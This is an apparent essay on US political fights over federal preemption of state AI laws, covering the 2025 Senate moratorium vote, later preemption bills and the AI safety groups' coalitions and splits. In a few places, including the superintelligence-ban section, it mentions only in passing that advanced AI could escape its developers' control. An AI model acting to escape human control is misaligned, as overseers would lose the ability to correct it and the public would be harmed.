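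Encode and ARI signed both of Demand Progress's letters, as did the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, is one of the best-known critics of the AI safety movement and its focus on extinction. In 2023, researchers worried about present harms had argued with those worried about extinction over which problem deserved public attention. Two years later, organizations from both sides could sign the same letter because the moratorium threatened state laws on both problems. The signatories mentioned catastrophic risks only in passing. After describing chatbots that encourage self-harm and algorithms that deny people health care, they noted that AI could also help someone carry out a cyberattack or produce a biological weapon.

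The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not sign either of Demand Progress's letters, but it was already lobbying against the moratorium and joined the letter of 30 June. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), its Action Fund, MIRI, PauseAI, ControlAI and the Secure AI Project are not on any of the lists for 19 May or 25, 27 and 30 June. None of them seems to have explained why. MIRI might not care much about state disclosure laws. The Action Fund's absence is more surprising because it lobbies in Washington and had sponsored SB 1047, the kind of law that the moratorium would have blocked.

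### A deal that lasted less than a day

By Thursday 26 June, Republican senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky had asked their majority leader, John Thune, to remove the moratorium from the bill. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that most of the Senate's 47 Democrats appeared ready to vote for its removal. If all 47 did, the three Republicans would bring the total to 50, one short of a majority. Opponents also told Obsolete they feared Thune would restore the moratorium at the last minute, in a final amendment full of Republican priorities.

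Blackburn mattered most because she was the loudest Republican critic and had specific objections. She wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to imitate musicians' voices. On 28 June she publicly shared the latest letter from Encode and its allies, writing "We must stand with them" about the groups that had signed it.

The next day, Blackburn made a deal with Cruz. The moratorium would last five years instead of ten, and states could keep enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. This was supposed to settle the matter, because if Blackburn could accept the moratorium, other doubtful Republicans probably could too.

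At 9:55 that evening, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI published *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), an analysis of the new text. They argued that Blackburn had probably failed to protect the laws she cared about. The text listed those laws as examples of "generally applicable" laws, which states could still enforce, but only if the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

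The ELVIS Act would struggle to meet that condition, because it almost exclusively targets AI and AI companies would bear nearly all of its burden. Tennessee could argue that the condition applied only to the last item on the list, the common law made by judges. Arnold and Bullock thought this reading unlikely, partly because of where the drafters had put a comma and partly because common law is so general that it would hardly ever burden AI in particular. Even if Tennessee were right, it would have to defend its reading in court, since any company facing enforcement could probably sue.

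On Monday 30 June, more than 130 organizations, led by Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and ARI, made the same argument in a letter to the whole Senate. They explained that many laws written for problems caused by AI "burden AI systems by design", and they gave the ELVIS Act its own paragraph, which suggests that they were writing largely for Blackburn. MacKenzie's announcement of the letter, *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium*, directed readers to further analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which the letter's drafters had evidently read.

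Others found the same flaw, including the privacy group EPIC (2025) and Public Citizen, whose technology advocate called the exemptions "meaningless". Common Sense Media complained on 30 June that Cruz and Blackburn had written the new text without consulting it, which was awkward for Blackburn because she presented herself as a defender of children. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, gathered objections from more than a dozen organizations in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, with the coalition's letter first. She also filed an amendment to remove the moratorium.

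At about 8 p.m. Blackburn announced that she could no longer accept the deal because it "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". An hour later, she filed her own amendment to remove the moratorium, with Cantwell as a cosponsor. Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, then joined them, which gave opponents a majority if every Democrat voted with them.

### Bannon, Davis and the letter

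Two men on the populist right, Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, gave a different account of why Blackburn changed her mind. Bannon, a former Trump aide, hosts the political show *War Room*, and Davis is a conservative lawyer with access to the White House. Nguyen reconstructed their Monday in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Davis phoned Bannon at 8 a.m., told him that the compromise was worse than the original, and took over the first hour of the show to attack it. Bannon then called Blackburn and promised that his audience would support her if she backed out. He announced at about 6 p.m. that she had done so, two hours before she confirmed it.

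Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the defeat. FLI's Van Beek broadly agreed, saying "It basically went down the way Mike Davis and Steve Bannon describe". His agreement is good evidence because FLI would have gained more from claiming the victory. But Van Beek also had a reason to credit Bannon and Davis, since AI safety groups would need conservative allies again, and he could not have known everything that happened in Blackburn's office.

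Blackburn's spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of the privacy association IAPP, writes in *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* that the groups' letter appears to have sparked her reversal. Blackburn wanted Cruz to remove the words about an undue or disproportionate burden, and she left the deal when he refused. This fits her statement on Tuesday that there were "problems with the language", whereas Bannon's promise of political support did not depend on the wording.

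Her announcement is consistent with either account. The groups' letter was about "kids" and "creators," and Davis had been warning that AI companies would censor conservatives. But she had prioritized all three for some time, so we can't tell from her wording who persuaded her. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) describes pressure from both directions at once.

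Both explanations are probably partly right. The letter gave Blackburn a respectable reason to abandon an agreement she had made the night before, and Bannon made it safer for her to do so in a party loyal to Trump. AI safety groups do not seem to have minded being associated with Bannon, and ARI itself posted a clip of him describing his call to Blackburn.

Davis may have influenced Trump more than he influenced the Senate. He told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. If they wrote only to Republicans, that is about 170 messages per Republican senator, which is noticeable but not overwhelming. He also urged Trump and his aides to stay neutral. The moratorium's supporters hoped Trump would endorse it publicly, and a rumor spread that he would do so at 1 a.m. Cruz said that Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement". But Trump never said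 anything specific in public, as Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) noted, even though his commerce secretary and his AI adviser both supported the moratorium.

Trump might well have saved the moratorium by speaking up for it, since few Republican senators wanted to oppose him over one clause in his most important bill. No AI safety group has claimed to have kept him quiet. If Davis did, he contributed something that Encode and ARI could not have.

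### How much credit do the safety groups deserve?

Nearly everyone who opposed the moratorium claimed some of the credit. Sanders called the vote "a monumental win for Republican Governors". In *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget*, Public Citizen credited attorneys general, state legislators, religious leaders, governors and advocacy groups. MacKenzie wrote in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that ARI had "helped to organize" the coalition of 130 groups and the letter from 260 legislators, an accurate and fairly modest claim. Encode's claim to have built the coalition against the moratorium is too broad. Encode helped lead the child-safety alliance, but Demand Progress had assembled 141 organizations before that alliance sent its first letter, and the civil rights groups organized themselves.

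On the Senate floor, Cruz also blamed outsiders, naming China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". He did not name the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had written to him and his colleagues.

Republican opponents of the moratorium had made the vote close long before Monday. The Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) attributes the defeat to weeks of pressure from conservatives, including governors, state lawmakers and the Heritage Foundation, an influential think tank. Hawley had promised on Bannon's show the previous Tuesday to get rid of the moratorium. In the House, which had passed the bill by a single vote, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted she had voted for it without knowing it contained the moratorium, and said she would vote against it if it came back unchanged.

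This conservative opposition did have some ties to the safety groups. Half the legislators who signed the letter that Encode and ARI helped to organize were Republicans, and ARI gave some of them a platform in Washington a few days before the vote. But there is no public evidence that either group was involved in the governors' letter, which probably influenced Republican senators more than any petition did.

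The safety groups' most valuable contribution was probably speed. The compromise could have become law within days, and most senators would not study the placement of a comma during an all-night session. The Institute for Law & AI published its analysis the same evening, and Encode and ARI had the contacts to help turn it into a letter from more than 130 organizations the next day. EPIC and Public Citizen also spotted the problem, so Blackburn would probably have heard about it anyway, but she might have heard later, or only from groups that a conservative senator was used to ignoring.

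### Why the vote was 99–1

Far fewer senators opposed the moratorium than the final vote suggests. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, said that Republican leaders knew they had lost after Blackburn left the deal, so they arranged a nearly unanimous vote to reunite their party before the vote on the whole bill. He called the result "a really close win" for opponents. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Chilson's remarks in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* and finds them believable.

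Other evidence supports this. Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for AI safeguards, told Woolf that everyone had realized in the middle of the night that "the votes weren’t there". The roll call took 15 minutes and ended at 4:24 a.m., according to the Senate Press Gallery (2025).

Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator to vote against removing the moratorium, and he does not seem to have been defending it. Mowshowitz believed he was voting against all amendments on principle, while someone with knowledge of the matter told Perrigo and Chow that the vote may have been a mistake. Brown and O'Brien noted that he opposed Trump's broader bill.

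Advocates could still cite the 99–1 vote. Few journalists were likely to explain how Senate leaders' efforts to save face had affected the margin, and "99–1" soon became shorthand for the idea that Congress had overwhelmingly rejected preemption. The House accepted the Senate's version, and Trump signed the bill on 4 July without the moratorium.

### Agreeing on what to oppose

Mowshowitz was pleased with the result but called the debate leading up to it "terrible". He thought the opposition that mattered came from Republicans worried about children, copyright, privacy and censorship, and had almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. This is mostly right, though Greene did say she would not vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines". Even the AI safety groups said little about catastrophes. The letter that Encode, ARI and FLI signed on 30 June contains nothing about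 biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although Demand Progress's progressive coalition had at least partly covered these topics.

Mowshowitz did not consider this dishonest. He argued that someone who wants to pass a law should explain what it is for, but that opponents of a bad proposal may point out whichever of its faults will persuade their audience. A commenter drew a more cynical lesson, that safety groups should also add other people's causes to their own bills. The sponsors of SB 1047 had done roughly that when they added a public computing cluster.

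Stopping the moratorium also let the groups avoid the question of what should replace it. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* quotes Brad Carson of ARI as saying in June that there was "room for a debate" about preempting a limited set of state laws if Congress also passed a federal framework. Public Citizen wanted federal law to set only a minimum that states could exceed. These positions are incompatible if the federal framework is weaker than the best state law, but in June 2025 both led the groups to oppose the moratorium.

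Soon after the moratorium's defeat, AI Now Institute co-director Amba Kak said in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era* that "it's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," but harder to decide what they did want. The groups could put off that decision for a while because the next attempt at preemption, in December 2025, also failed.

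## Did the alliance hold when Congress turned to writing a federal law?

In November 2025, less than five months after the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, supporters of preemption tried to add a ban on state AI laws to a defense spending bill that Congress had to pass. They failed again, and opponents again only had to agree on what they were against. The alliance faced a harder test in June 2026, when two House members offered federal safety rules for the largest AI developers in return for a three-year freeze on some state laws. Leading AI safety groups and more than 130 civil society organizations opposed the offer. They were less united about a narrower version in July, but 20 organizations agreed in September on what a federal law should contain.

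### From the defense bill to an executive order

Demand Progress had assembled 141 organizations against the moratorium in May 2025. More than 250 organizations signed its letter about the defense bill, including Mozilla, Friends of the Earth and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). The signatories warned about harm to civil rights, children's privacy and family budgets, as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

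On 11 December, President Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the federal broadband program, which Senator Cruz had used as leverage for the moratorium. But a president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so overriding them wholesale still required Congress. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

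### Audits in return for a freeze

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. She said that Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities, had persuaded her to act, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Its author, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, had helped write the overnight analysis of Senator Blackburn's 2025 compromise.

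In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft meant to attract criticism before a bill is formally introduced. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes its main safety rules. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish a safety framework, as California's SB 53 already required, and report critical incidents within 15 days and imminent risks within 24 hours. It would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to examine it twice a year. These auditors would judge whether the company's safety measures were adequate, a judgment Illinois does not require. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

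In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though they could still regulate how people use and deploy models. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call pointed out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

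### Why the groups said no

ARI started advertising in Massachusetts against "a ban on state AI legislation" a few days before Trahan published the draft. Its president, Brad Carson, said the bill would turn federal rules from a minimum that states may exceed into a limit on how far they can go, which he called a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, was friendlier. He praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

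Both leaders had objections that went well beyond frontier safety. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* puts frontier risk last, after civil rights, labor, children and artists. ARI linked these subjects by arguing that only a model's developer can change its training, so a company that merely offers the model in an app often cannot fix a dangerous or biased one. If a state wants chatbots that don't encourage suicide, ARI argued, it has to regulate development, and the draft would stop it from doing so. ARI also left room for a deal, writing that it would never oppose a thoughtful federal framework just because it did not go far enough.

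Demand Progress seemed less open to compromise. On 18 June it sent congressional leaders a letter from more than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, the Consumer Federation of America, Public Citizen and the Young People's Alliance. The signatories said the draft would freeze state lawmaking for fear of a patchwork of conflicting rules, and that no such patchwork had appeared (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026).

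Industry could counter that states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to a count by CCIA, a technology trade group, reported by Broadband Breakfast. But that total covers every kind of AI law. Only three states had passed laws like SB 53, and Bullock describes their transparency rules as substantially identical, so Demand Progress was right about the patchwork, at least on frontier safety.

In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". Her claim ignores the draft's audits, but it was close to the truth from a child-safety group's perspective, because the new safeguards mainly concerned catastrophes, while the state laws at risk concerned children.

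### Bullock's case for a narrower bargain

Bullock disagreed with both the people who wrote the draft and many of its critics. He called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought passing it as written would do more harm than good.

Bullock favored federal rules mainly because states are poorly equipped to enforce their own. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their auditors. He expects auditors to compete for this business by causing as little trouble as possible, and the Illinois law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules against that. Under the draft, a federal agency would license auditors, revoke the licenses of bad ones and regulate conflicts of interest. California's law has a similar weakness. Elon Musk's xAI complies with it by publishing a safety framework that Bullock describes as barebones, and the state has no realistic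 way to demand a better one.

Bullock also argued that Washington would restrict AI models with or without a new law. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The administration relied on powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no formal chance to object. Bullock did not say whether the decision was right, but he wanted Congress to set out a proper procedure before the next emergency.

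Anyone worried about catastrophic risks had something to lose by refusing the draft, since its audits were potentially better than anything the safety groups had won in the states. Bullock objected to the concessions required to get them.

No earlier preemption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have to decide what it meant. Bullock expected them to look at a state law's effects as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that a California ban on selling certain pork formally regulated sales but worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. A court might likewise decide that a state law on chatbots regulates development if companies can comply only by retraining their models.

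On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps Idaho's chatbot safety law. Bullock worried even more about laws that states had not passed yet. He expected that as AI became more capable, states would pass laws between 2027 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026, and the freeze would have blocked many of them.

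He proposed what he called one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would replace state laws on audits, transparency and incident reports for catastrophic risks with federal rules on the same subjects. Everything else would remain with the states. If the draft clearly did only this, he wrote, "an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community" would probably support it or stay neutral, and he thought other opponents, such as child-safety advocates, would too.

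Bullock knows the field well, but he cited no survey or public commitments for this prediction. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* supports it only partly, because ARI accepted the idea of a trade but wanted considerably more in return than Bullock did. ARI would accept narrow preemption if the government set mandatory safety standards, required serious testing, could stop a dangerous model and ensured independent compliance checks. In ARI's view, a federal law that failed any of these conditions should not override any state law on frontier AI.

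Under Bullock's bargain, AI safety groups would give up the three state laws they had spent years fighting for, in the hope of something better. Child-safety, labor and privacy groups would lose almost nothing of their own but would gain little from the federal rules.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan tested the prediction within weeks by introducing the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill kept the draft's main safety rules but narrowed its preemption. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, both sponsors still listed a single national standard among the bill's benefits. The table draws on Bullock and Roll Call for the June draft, and on ARI and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the July bill.

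| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State rules blocked | Any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model | New duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| Duration | Three years | No end date |
| Developers whose auditors judge the adequacy of their safety measures | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years |
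| Regulator | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new under secretary of commerce |
| Maximum fine | $1 million a day | $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

The bill expressly protected state laws about minors, laws about how people use and deploy AI, and general laws that do not single out AI. It also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model for up to 90 days at a time if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, so the bill dealt with Bullock's complaint about improvised decisions.

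Less than a week later, Trahan's office published a collection of statements praising the FRONTIER Act. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it was "very much a step in the right direction" and that important issues remained. AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

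The words "Broad Coalition Lauds" in the title of the release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *What They're Saying*, overstate the support it contains. Calvin's statement was well short of an endorsement, and a sponsor can choose whom to quote. Some of those quoted also had a stake in the audits. Fathom, for example, promotes the kind of independent verification that the bill would create a market for. The release quoted no unions, and it did not quote Common Sense Media, Public Citizen or Demand Progress.

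ARI gave the most critical response of any major safety group. Carson was "pleased" that the sponsors had addressed some concerns, but in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* he objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to develop. He also warned that loose drafting might cause the bill to override state laws meant to protect patients and consumers.

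Carson's other main objection was that the bill let developers judge their own safety measures before releasing a model, although they profit from the release. The bill defined acceptable measures as ones that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The government could step in after the release, but only if the danger was imminent. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had been stricter about releases.

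### Would partner groups accept the bargain?

The clearest evidence that a partner group would accept the revised FRONTIER Act comes from Public Knowledge, a consumer organization. In June it opposed the draft because the preemption clause would stop states from making even modest rules on AI transparency and evaluation. After the sponsors narrowed the clause, its senior policy counsel, Nicholas Garcia, called the bill "the best proposal (so far)". Trahan's office credited the rewrite for this change of position in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

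The July bill would still have stopped states from adding transparency and audit rules for catastrophic risks, so Public Knowledge did not get everything it wanted. But the bill would have kept state laws on privacy and consumer protection, which matter more to a consumer group. That fits Bullock's theory that partners mainly objected to losing laws on their own subjects.

One group is not much of a test, though. Common Sense Media and the unions did not join in the praise, and it is unclear whether they opposed the bill, were neutral, or were silent for some unrelated reason. Bullock had predicted that child-safety advocates would either support a narrower bill or stay neutral, so their silence is consistent with his prediction but only weak evidence for it. The sponsors had also removed the preemption's three-year limit when they narrowed it, which gave even a group satisfied with the narrower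 scope a new reason to hesitate.

The alliance had loosened by August. Encode and ARI had jointly led a letter against the moratorium in 2025, but Encode welcomed the FRONTIER Act with reservations, while ARI listed the bill's flaws. Public Knowledge backed it. None of the three publicly attacked the others, and all were still asking for a stronger law.

### The letter of 16 September

The next disputed draft came from the Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had already made her concerns public on 9 September.

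Groups from the left and right were writing letters together again by then. More than two dozen had asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. On 16 September, 20 organizations and five individuals sent the Senate a much more ambitious letter, which ARI (2026) published. They made three demands:

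- The government, and not AI companies, must set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators must examine advanced models before companies deploy them, including for internal use, and audits must be compulsory.
- Federal law must be a strong floor that leaves states free to add further rules.

The first demand went well beyond SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which let companies write their own safety plans. The list included all four groups that had sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53, if one counts Economic Security Project Action as the national affiliate of the California group. These groups wanted a law closer to SB 1047 than to the compromise that had passed.

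The third demand was also stricter than some signatories' own positions. ARI had said it would accept narrow preemption in return for a strong enough framework, and Public Knowledge had backed a bill with permanent preemption, yet both signed a letter that asked Congress to let states go further. The letter also said that Congress should not give up strong state laws for "weaker federal standards". A group willing to exchange those laws for stronger federal standards could accept that wording. The demand for a floor was harder to reconcile with Bullock's bargain, and the Institute for Law & AI did not sign.

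The signatories wrote that the most advanced AI systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and they cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. At least a dozen of the 20 organizations work mainly on other issues. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge work on consumer issues, Common Sense Media on children and media, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies on marriage and family life. Many of the partner groups had not signed a similar warning in the earlier campaigns.

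After AI safety groups signed letters about chatbots and children in 2025, child-safety and consumer groups signed this letter about catastrophe, which mentioned chatbot rules for children only among "other important measures". Unlike the 2023 statement on extinction, this letter committed organizations as well as individuals and included specific demands.

The word "plausibly" made the sentence easier to sign, since a group could accept that AI might threaten humanity's existence without thinking it likely. The list of signatories was much shorter than Demand Progress's, and no unions signed, including SEIU. Demand Progress signed through its lobbying arm, but most of its 130 allies did not. The reference to existential risk may have discouraged some of them, or ARI and its partners may have wanted a small group that could agree on details.

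The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Secure AI Project both signed, though neither had signed the main letters against the moratorium. Malo Bourgon of MIRI also signed, as an individual. The signatories described their demands as a minimum, so he could sign without giving up MIRI's aim of a halt.

### After the midterm elections

The Senate talks did not produce a bill that month. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether senators could introduce one before the election. On 7 October, Cantwell released her own principles, which included a role for the federal government in testing AI (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

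On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The revised bill replaced the preemption clause with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. This was essentially what the September letter had asked for in its third demand. It would also protect future state laws, which Bullock had been most worried about losing.

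The groups can't take all the credit for Trahan's new summary. They had written to the Senate, and she sits in the House. Other Democrats had also criticized her over preemption, and the summary came two weeks after Democrats won control of the House, which gave them less reason to trade away state laws. But the groups had opposed a ceiling since June, and by November Trahan could see that many of them had already agreed on the alternative.

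LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The groups have had little chance to endorse the new version, since Trahan had not released its full text by the end of November. Of the partner groups, Public Knowledge has most clearly supported the July version publicly. Encode and AVERI are sympathetic critics. The change to a floor removes one of ARI's main objections, but not its complaint about who decides on a release.

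The bill also has competition. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) on the same day as Trahan's summary, but that legislation is still only an outline. In the Senate, Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act in July to create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The Sanders–Casar bill for a pause would go much further. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

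Trahan's concession may help unite the groups but make the bill harder to pass. Obernolte wanted one national standard, and companies had a reason to accept federal audits if the audits replaced state rules. If the federal law only set a floor, companies could face both the audits and state rules. A new Democratic majority may not object to that, but Trump would still have to sign the bill, and his administration had asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard.

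## When have AI safety groups declined to act together?

All four organizations that had sponsored California's safety bills signed the Senate letter of 16 September 2026, if the signature of Economic Security California Action's national affiliate is counted. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and nobody from the other three signed it on the first day. None of the three seems to have explained why, and the list later grew about tenfold, so their absence on the first day is only weak evidence that they refused. The disagreements explained in public are mostly about whether to ban superintelligence and whether a company that worries about AI should be building it.

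### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably.

Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the statement, as they had CAIS's 2023 statement on extinction. Steve Bannon, who had helped to defeat the moratorium that summer, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also signed. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the CAIS statement but did not sign this one. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, wrote on LessWrong that he had invited the heads of the leading American AI companies to sign and that none had accepted.

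Tegmark concluded that people in AI safety had split into two camps: those who want to race to superintelligence safely, usually because they believe somebody will build it anyway, and those who do not want a race at all. He argued that both camps had signed in 2023 and that the new statement separated them. Some commenters thought this left out people like themselves, who dislike the race but doubt that a ban can be achieved and would rather make the systems safer in the meantime.

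Dean Ball, the policy writer who had criticized SB 1047, called the statement too vague to turn into policy. He also asked how scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe if nobody was allowed to build it. Supporters can reply that drug companies have to prove a drug is safe before selling it. But a drug company can first test its product on a few hundred people, and the equivalent test is much less clear for a system that might escape its developer's control.

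Ball does not run an AI safety organization, so his objections can't explain what those organizations did. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI want the United States to keep its lead in AI, a goal that would be hard to reconcile with a ban unless China accepted one too. Neither seems to have given this as a reason for not signing, and there is no good evidence that either refused to sign.

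### Did the groups that want a halt support the bills?

PauseAI and MIRI are not listed as supporters of either California bill, and neither they nor ControlAI signed the main letters against the moratorium. None of the three appears to have campaigned against the bills or defended the moratorium. A group can also help a bill without registering support, for example by asking its volunteers to call the governor.

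ControlAI has come closest to stating a reason. Its rule against policies that ignore the extinction risk from superintelligence would probably exclude a disclosure law such as SB 53. This is an inference, because ControlAI's own examples do not include state safety bills.

PauseAI volunteers asked politicians to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act in 2026, so the group does not reject modest bills on principle. Because that bill is mainly about testing, as SB 1047 largely was, it is unclear why PauseAI would have objected to SB 1047.

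MIRI is the least clear case of the three. It wants AI development to stop, but its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, signed the Senate letter of 16 September, whose proposals would let development continue under binding standards. He signed as an individual, so MIRI took no position.

FLI has worked for bills that offer far less than it wants. It asked for a six-month pause in 2023 and a ban on superintelligence in 2025, but it also advertised for SB 1047, supported SB 53 and lobbied against the moratorium. The strength of the other groups' demands therefore doesn't fully explain their absence. FLI has many more staff than PauseAI and has employed lobbyists in Washington, so it can pursue a ban and a transparency bill at the same time.

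### "Not a safe AI company"

*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on its own website on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It says Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors and employees, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It ends by urging people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

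The preamble acknowledges that other companies are in the same race, but it singles out Anthropic because the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends.

The website listed about 90 people on the first day. They included Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Jason Van Beek of FLI; Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy of ControlAI; the leaders of PauseAI and PauseAI US; and David Krueger, who had initiated the 2023 statement. The leaders of MIRI, PauseAI, ControlAI and CAIS were all listed, though their organizations had been absent from the main letters against the moratorium. Nobody from Encode or ARI, which had led some of those letters, was listed.

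The list also included opponents of the AI safety movement. Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Émile Torres, a philosopher, campaigns against the ideas behind much of AI safety. Others on the list were advocates of open-source AI, novelists, and mathematicians with no obvious stake in AI policy. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, as saying that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything".

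The signers could join together partly because the charge of self-serving regulation leaves open what is wrong with the regulation. Someone who wants strict rules can object that Anthropic's proposals are too weak, while an accelerationist can object that they would shut out smaller competitors. These objections call for opposite remedies, but the signers didn't have to choose one because the statement proposes no law.

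About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank 2026), and more than 1,000 by 24 November. Anyone could sign through a form on the site, so the total is a poor measure of expert opinion. The names of the early signers are more informative.

### CAIS's two accounts of its role

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced in its press release on the day, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined a rare coalition of prominent figures" in signing the statement. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, an issue of CAIS's newsletter, that the statement "was led by CAIS". Constantin had already named CAIS as the organizer, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belonged to CAIS.

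The word "joined" was at best incomplete, because it suggested that CAIS had added its name to other people's initiative and made the coalition look more spontaneous than it was. Hendrycks's name came last on the first day's list, which would have given a casual reader the same impression. But CAIS corrected this itself within a week, and its role was never hard to discover.

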